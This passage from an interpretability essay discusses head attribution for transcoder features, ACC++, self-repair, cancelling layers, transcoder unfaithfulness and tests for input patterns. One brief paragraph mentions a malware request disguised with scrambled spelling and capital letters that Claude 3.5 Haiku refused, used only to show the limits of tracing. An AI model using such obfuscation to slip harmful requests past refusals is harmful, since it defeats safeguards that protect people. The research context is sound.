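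*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a property the researchers suspect the head uses. They compare queries with keys that share the property and with keys that don't, and the difference shows which directions in the QK circuit encode it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied heads that find the right box in prompts such as "the jam is in box Z". These heads used the jam's position in the list, which took two or three dimensions, and the identity of the word "jam", which took nine or ten.

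Researchers can split each token's score into parts due to list position and word identity, plus an unexplained remainder. In one experiment, exchanging both properties between two boxes moved most of the attention from one to the other. The remainder shows how much the explanation leaves out. This method requires researchers to guess the relevant properties in advance.

ACC++, the method that *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces, needs neither an SAE nor a guess, and it takes the competition between tokens into account. It explains why a head attends from one token to another in four steps:

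1. It breaks $W_{QK}$ into pairs of directions, one for the query side and one for the key side, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
2. It splits the residual stream at each of the two tokens into the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers and the token's embedding. The part of one such output that lies along one direction is a candidate signal.
3. It estimates how much each signal affects the attention weight itself, after the competition with other tokens. A signal that raises all the scores equally gets no credit.
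4. It removes the signals one at a time, starting with the most important, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.

The removals happen only in the calculation of this head's attention, so one run of the model is enough. ACC++ can then repeat the procedure for each earlier head that supplied a signal. An older version of the method estimated effects on the scores instead of the weights, and chose the directions and the earlier components separately. On sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, ACC++ found far smaller circuits:

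| Model | Links, older version | Links, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

The standard for "interpretable" here is modest. A language model, given a short description of the signal, had to accept that description for strong examples significantly more often than for random ones.

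Most of the signals use a single direction. ACC++ only has to find enough signals to bring one attention weight below the threshold, while Jermyn and colleagues were trying to reproduce whole attention patterns, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The signals show that a head can attend to the same kind of token for different reasons. In GPT-2 Small, head 9.9 attends to the name that the model should predict. On "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the explainer model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 uses that signal to find the name. When the correct name comes first in the pair, that signal can't identify it, so the head relies on more general signals about parallel structure. Head attribution would not distinguish the two cases, because head 9.9 copies a name in both.

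ACC++ could probably have traced the attention to "a" back to the head that read "chikumbuso", because it also looks for signals at the source token. But when an MLP layer wrote the signal, ACC++ identifies only the layer, not the inputs that caused the layer to write it. The threshold for including a signal is also a rule of thumb that depends on the model and dataset, and lowering it would add signals to the explanation.

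## Does a large attribution mean that the head is a cause?

Suppose a feature has an activation of 4.0 at "proposal", and head attribution gives one head a share of 3.0 from the earlier word "this". It is natural to conclude that the head caused the feature to fire, but this could mean three different things:

- In this run of the model, the head added 3.0 to the feature.
- Without the head, the feature would be much weaker.
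- With another word in place of "this", the feature would be much weaker.

Head attribution establishes only how much the head added. The other two claims are about what would happen if something changed, and the rest of the model may react to the change. In this invented example, a second head sits in a later layer, but still before the feature:

| | Normal run | First head removed | "this" replaced with "a" |
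|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 3.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Later head | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Activation** | **4.0** | **3.5** | **1.1** |

Removing the first head lowers the activation by only 0.5, because the later head's contribution rises by 2.5. Replacing the word lowers the activation by 2.9, because neither head has much left to copy. The activation therefore depends strongly on the word, even though the later head can largely compensate for removing the first.

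A word can also matter with almost no share, as "twitter" does for the web address feature.

### Direct and total effects

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates these quantities using terms from causal analysis. The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the outcome when every other component keeps its original output. The total effect is the change when the other components' outputs can change in response. In the example, removing the first head has a direct effect of −3.0 and a total effect of −0.5.

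If attention and normalisation are held fixed, a head's shares sum to the negative of the direct effect of zeroing its output. An ablation is therefore needed only to measure the total effect.

A head's direct and total effects on a feature's pre-activation can differ more when more components lie between the head and the feature. In models that run a layer's heads before its MLP, no component lies between a head and a transcoder feature in the same layer, so none can compensate and the two effects agree apart from normalisation. If the head is ten layers earlier, many components can respond to a change in its output.

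### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with the same layer's output on other prompts. They then measured every layer's direct contribution to the logit of the word the model had originally predicted.

They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, it was smaller. For example, when they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the predicted word, lowered it less after the removal. In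 the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Earlier researchers had seen similar "backup" heads in GPT-2 Small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so its backup behaviour must have another cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would favour models that keep working when a component fails.

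The 70% figure is for whole layers and the model's output, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether features show the same effect. A feature halfway through the model has fewer layers before it that could compensate, so its figure may well be lower.

Kamath and colleagues also found some evidence of compensation among individual heads. They suspected it in the "Aunt Sally" experiment because they had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many, as one would expect if other heads normally start attending to "Sally" once the first ones stop. They did not study the effect further.

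The share is still correct when self-repair occurs. The first head supplied 3.0 of the activation in the normal run, whatever another head would have done in its absence. Similarly, the mains powers a hospital's lights even if a backup generator would keep them on when the mains failed. Ameisen and colleagues also call necessity a somewhat restrictive standard, because several mechanisms often work in parallel and none of them may be strictly necessary.

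The share is the right quantity for explaining why a feature fired on a particular text. Predicting whether removing a head would switch the feature off requires the total effect, and a large share is only a reason to measure that effect.

### Contributions that cancel

A small total effect can also have a different explanation. Suppose the head adds 3.0, the next MLP layer partly reverses this by adding −2.5, and everything else adds 3.5, so the activation is again 4.0. Without the head, the MLP layer has nothing to reverse and its −2.5 disappears too. The activation therefore falls to 3.5, as in the self-repair example. But this time the head never supplied most of the activation, because its net contribution was only 0.5.

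Such reversals seem to be common. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vector each layer adds to the residual stream with the one the next layer adds. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Gemma and Llama 3, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show it.

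To test whether the next layer was reacting to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added something in the same direction, which looks like self-repair. Among the directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly, the next layer tended to cancel some almost completely and reinforce others by about half.

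MLP layers appear to do most of the reversing, and they oppose both the attention layer just before them and the previous MLP layer. A transcoder feature in the same layer as a head reads the head's output before the MLP layer acts on it, but features in later layers read the residual stream afterwards, when part of that output may be gone. Attribution for a later feature still gives the head its full share and counts the reversal separately, as a negative contribution from the MLP layer.

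Reversals were also more frequent later in a text and on tokens such as numbers, punctuation and newlines, whose meaning tends to depend on context. One might particularly want to use head attribution in these places. However, a similarity of −0.2 between whole layers doesn't show how much of any one feature's input cancels, since the feature responds to a single direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add several possible features and the next layer removes the wrong ones, but they did not test this.

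The full list of contributions is still correct, and it includes the −2.5. A researcher who sees the list can tell cancellation from self-repair without removing anything, because a backup head contributes little in the normal run, while a reversing layer contributes a large negative amount. But if a method reports only the largest head shares, an input pattern made from those shares would look the same in both cases.

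### Thresholds and joint conditions

When a feature has a threshold, removing a head with a small share can turn the feature off. Suppose a feature uses JumpReLU with a threshold of 2.5 and has a pre-activation of 3.0. A head with a share of 0.6 supplies only a fifth of the pre-activation, but removing it would leave 2.4, which is below the threshold, so the activation would drop from 3.0 to zero. Keeping only the heads with large shares could easily discard this head.

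Thresholds can also make a feature require contributions from several heads at once. If the bias is −3.0 and two heads add 2.0 each, the activation is 1.0. Removing either head leaves −1.0, which ReLU turns into zero. Each head is therefore necessary, and their separate removal effects add up to 2.0, twice the activation. Neither head should be credited with the whole activation, because neither could have produced any of it alone.

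Head attribution handles this simple case reasonably well because both heads have large shares. It does worse when an earlier layer combines the conditions. For example, an MLP layer at the source token might produce certain information only if two earlier words are both present. The head then copies the result, and the source token gets the entire share. A researcher would have to trace the share further back to find the two words, and would still need to change them separately and together to learn that the model requires both.

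Kamath and colleagues found a possible example in their experiments on how a model judges whether a banana is yellow or red. Scaling the output of even one concordance or discordance head reversed the model's answer, and scaling several heads strengthened the effect. But it took larger changes to turn a "no" into a "yes" than to turn a "yes" into a "no". One explanation they offer is that several concordance heads each check a different aspect of a statement, and the model answers yes only if every check passes, while one strong signal against the statement is enough for a no. They haven't tested this, but it would mean that a head's importance depends on the results of the other heads' checks.

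A cause can also work by suppressing a feature. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Features for well-known people suppress these "can't answer" features. A suppressed feature has an activation of zero, so it contributes nothing to later features, and a list of contributions won't show that its absence was essential. Changing a source token and rerunning the model can reveal this kind of cause, because the suppressed feature can then become active.

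### What no feature accounts for

The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The error nodes in their graphs have no inputs, so tracing stops at them.

In one case, someone used scrambled spelling and capital letters to disguise a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so it was impossible to find out where the refusal features came from.

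Head attribution is less vulnerable to this than methods that trace features, because it multiplies the encoder vector with the model's actual residual stream, which includes whatever the transcoders miss. If a head copies information that no feature represents, the head and source token still get the correct share of the attribution. But the information has no label, so an input pattern could contain the right word without showing why it mattered.

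### How well attributions predict interventions

For the reasons above, attributions can fail to predict what an intervention will do. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well they predict it for pairs of features in their attribution graphs. They calculated how much one feature influenced another through all the paths between them, then ablated the earlier feature in the real model and recorded how much the later one changed. The Spearman correlation between the two measures, which compares their rankings, was 0.72. This makes attributions a good guide to which interventions will matter, but not a replacement for running them.

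The result may be too favourable to head attribution, which counts only direct contributions. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, influence through all paths predicted how ablating a feature would change the model's output significantly better than direct attribution did. Golimblevskaia and colleagues do not report a similar comparison for the shares of individual heads.

Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the real model and in the frozen-attention version that their graphs are based on, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. This is another reason to trust short paths more than long ones.

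### Does the transcoder compute what the model computes?

Attribution explains what makes a feature active, but the feature belongs to the transcoder, a separate network that might produce the same outputs as the MLP layer in a different way. If it does, a head's share of the feature's activation could be exactly right even though the feature corresponds to no real step in the model's computation.

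Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. The toy model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra feature that fires on this input and produces its whole output at once, although the model processes this input like any other. This happened because training penalizes active features, and the extra feature lets the transcoder handle the repeated input with one active feature instead of three.

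This misleads attribution. Suppose the extra feature's activation is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, which is 1 on the repeated input. Changing the second number to 0 would switch the feature off, so the first output seems to depend on the second number, although in the model it depends only on the first number. Repeated phrases in real training text, such as standard licence wording, could have the same effect on a transcoder for a language model.

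Olah also gives the best reply, which is that each transcoder replaces only one layer and has to match that layer's real output. This leaves it much less freedom than matching only the final answer would. Two sorting algorithms can return the same list by different methods, but if they also agree after every step, they are probably the same algorithm.

Olah reduced the problem further by adding a training penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, which describe how their outputs respond to small changes in the input. This removed the extra feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the results as preliminary and doesn't expect an exact match between the Jacobians to be desirable in real models, where superposition affects the Jacobian too.

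The reply about single steps doesn't hold for cross-layer transcoders, because their features can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests them on a small model that computes a logical function in two steps. The first layer checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second layer checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced every output but skipped the second step. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly.

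The usual training penalty encourages this, because once an early feature is active, having it write to more layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features later. A graph of a real model could therefore show a word leading straight to an answer when the model had computed an intermediate idea first. Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With ordinary transcoders, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to reinforce each other across layers. The cross-layer version merged the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this interaction.

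CircuitLens uses ordinary transcoders for Gemma. These transcoders can't take this shortcut because each feature writes to only one layer. In the logical toy model, an ordinary transcoder learned the second step. The memorised input in Olah's example is therefore the more relevant concern for CircuitLens.

Neither result affects the claim that a word or head makes the feature active. Researchers can test that claim in the original model by changing the word or head and multiplying the new residual stream by the encoder vector. But they can't assume that the model uses the feature for anything.

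Even a feature that looks relevant may have no effect on the answer. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described two features for "green" that fire on the same token when Claude is asked the colour of grass. The texts that most strongly activate them look alike, and both features promote words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect. The second feature matters for colour codes. When Claude was asked about the hex value of green, inhibiting that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

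The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to predict which feature in each group would affect a particular answer. Given only the texts that most activate each feature, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. Its score improved to 0.381 when it was also given the later features that each candidate connects to. Even an accurate description of what activates a feature is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does.

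### Testing an input pattern

CircuitLens passes its masked patterns straight to the explainer model. Golimblevskaia and colleagues don't report checking whether the kept words make the feature fire, as WeightLens does for single tokens, or whether the selected heads are needed. The clarity score tests only the finished description, so a low score could come from a problem in the attribution, the masking or the explainer model. Three experiments would test the patterns directly.

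A researcher can test whether a pattern is complete by keeping only its words and checking that the feature still fires. Replacing the other words with neutral ones is probably better than deleting them, because deletion moves the remaining tokens closer together and produces very unusual text. The pattern "board [...] black" should fail this test, which would show that the first "black" was missing. As a control, the researcher would keep the activating token and an equal number of randomly chosen earlier words.

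One test is to **swap a source token** by comparing two sentences that differ in one word. For L12F619, the feature for things already mentioned or marked as definite, the pair could contain "this proposal" and "a proposal". If the proposed reading is right, changing "this" to "a" should lower the activation much more than changing a word with a small share. If the two sentences have the same number of tokens, rerunning the second with the attention patterns from the first would show how much of the fall came from the information copied and how much from changes in attention.

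The researcher would **ablate the selected heads** by replacing their outputs at the activating token with their outputs from other texts, and do the same for random heads from the same layers. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect of ablation varied a lot with the replacement, so they averaged over 15 replacements. Repeating the experiment with all later heads frozen would separate the selected heads' own contribution from any compensation by other heads.

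In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this last experiment on an image classifier, ResNet-50. Their method finds groups of channels, roughly the image equivalent of neurons, that contribute to the output together. Removing the 2% of channels most relevant to black widow spiders greatly reduced accuracy on that class but barely affected others. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise the spiders and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, channels chosen by contribution worked better than channels chosen by activation. Image channels are very different from attention heads, but the design would transfer. The check on unrelated classes would become a check on whether other features at the same token stay the same.

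The results are most informative in combination:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word and ablating the heads both weaken the feature | The word drives the feature through these heads |
| Only swapping the word weakens it | Other heads carry the same information or take over |
| Only ablating the heads weakens it | The heads copy something that the original word and its replacement share |
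| The feature doesn't fire on the kept words | The pattern omits a necessary condition |

Testing one text takes 34 runs of the model if each of the first two experiments has one control run and the selected and random heads get 15 replacements each. CircuitLens samples 100 texts per feature, so testing them all would take 3,400 runs, which is not out of proportion to the number of passes that its output analysis already needs. Testing ten texts per feature would take only 340 runs and would probably be enough to identify the patterns that fail badly.
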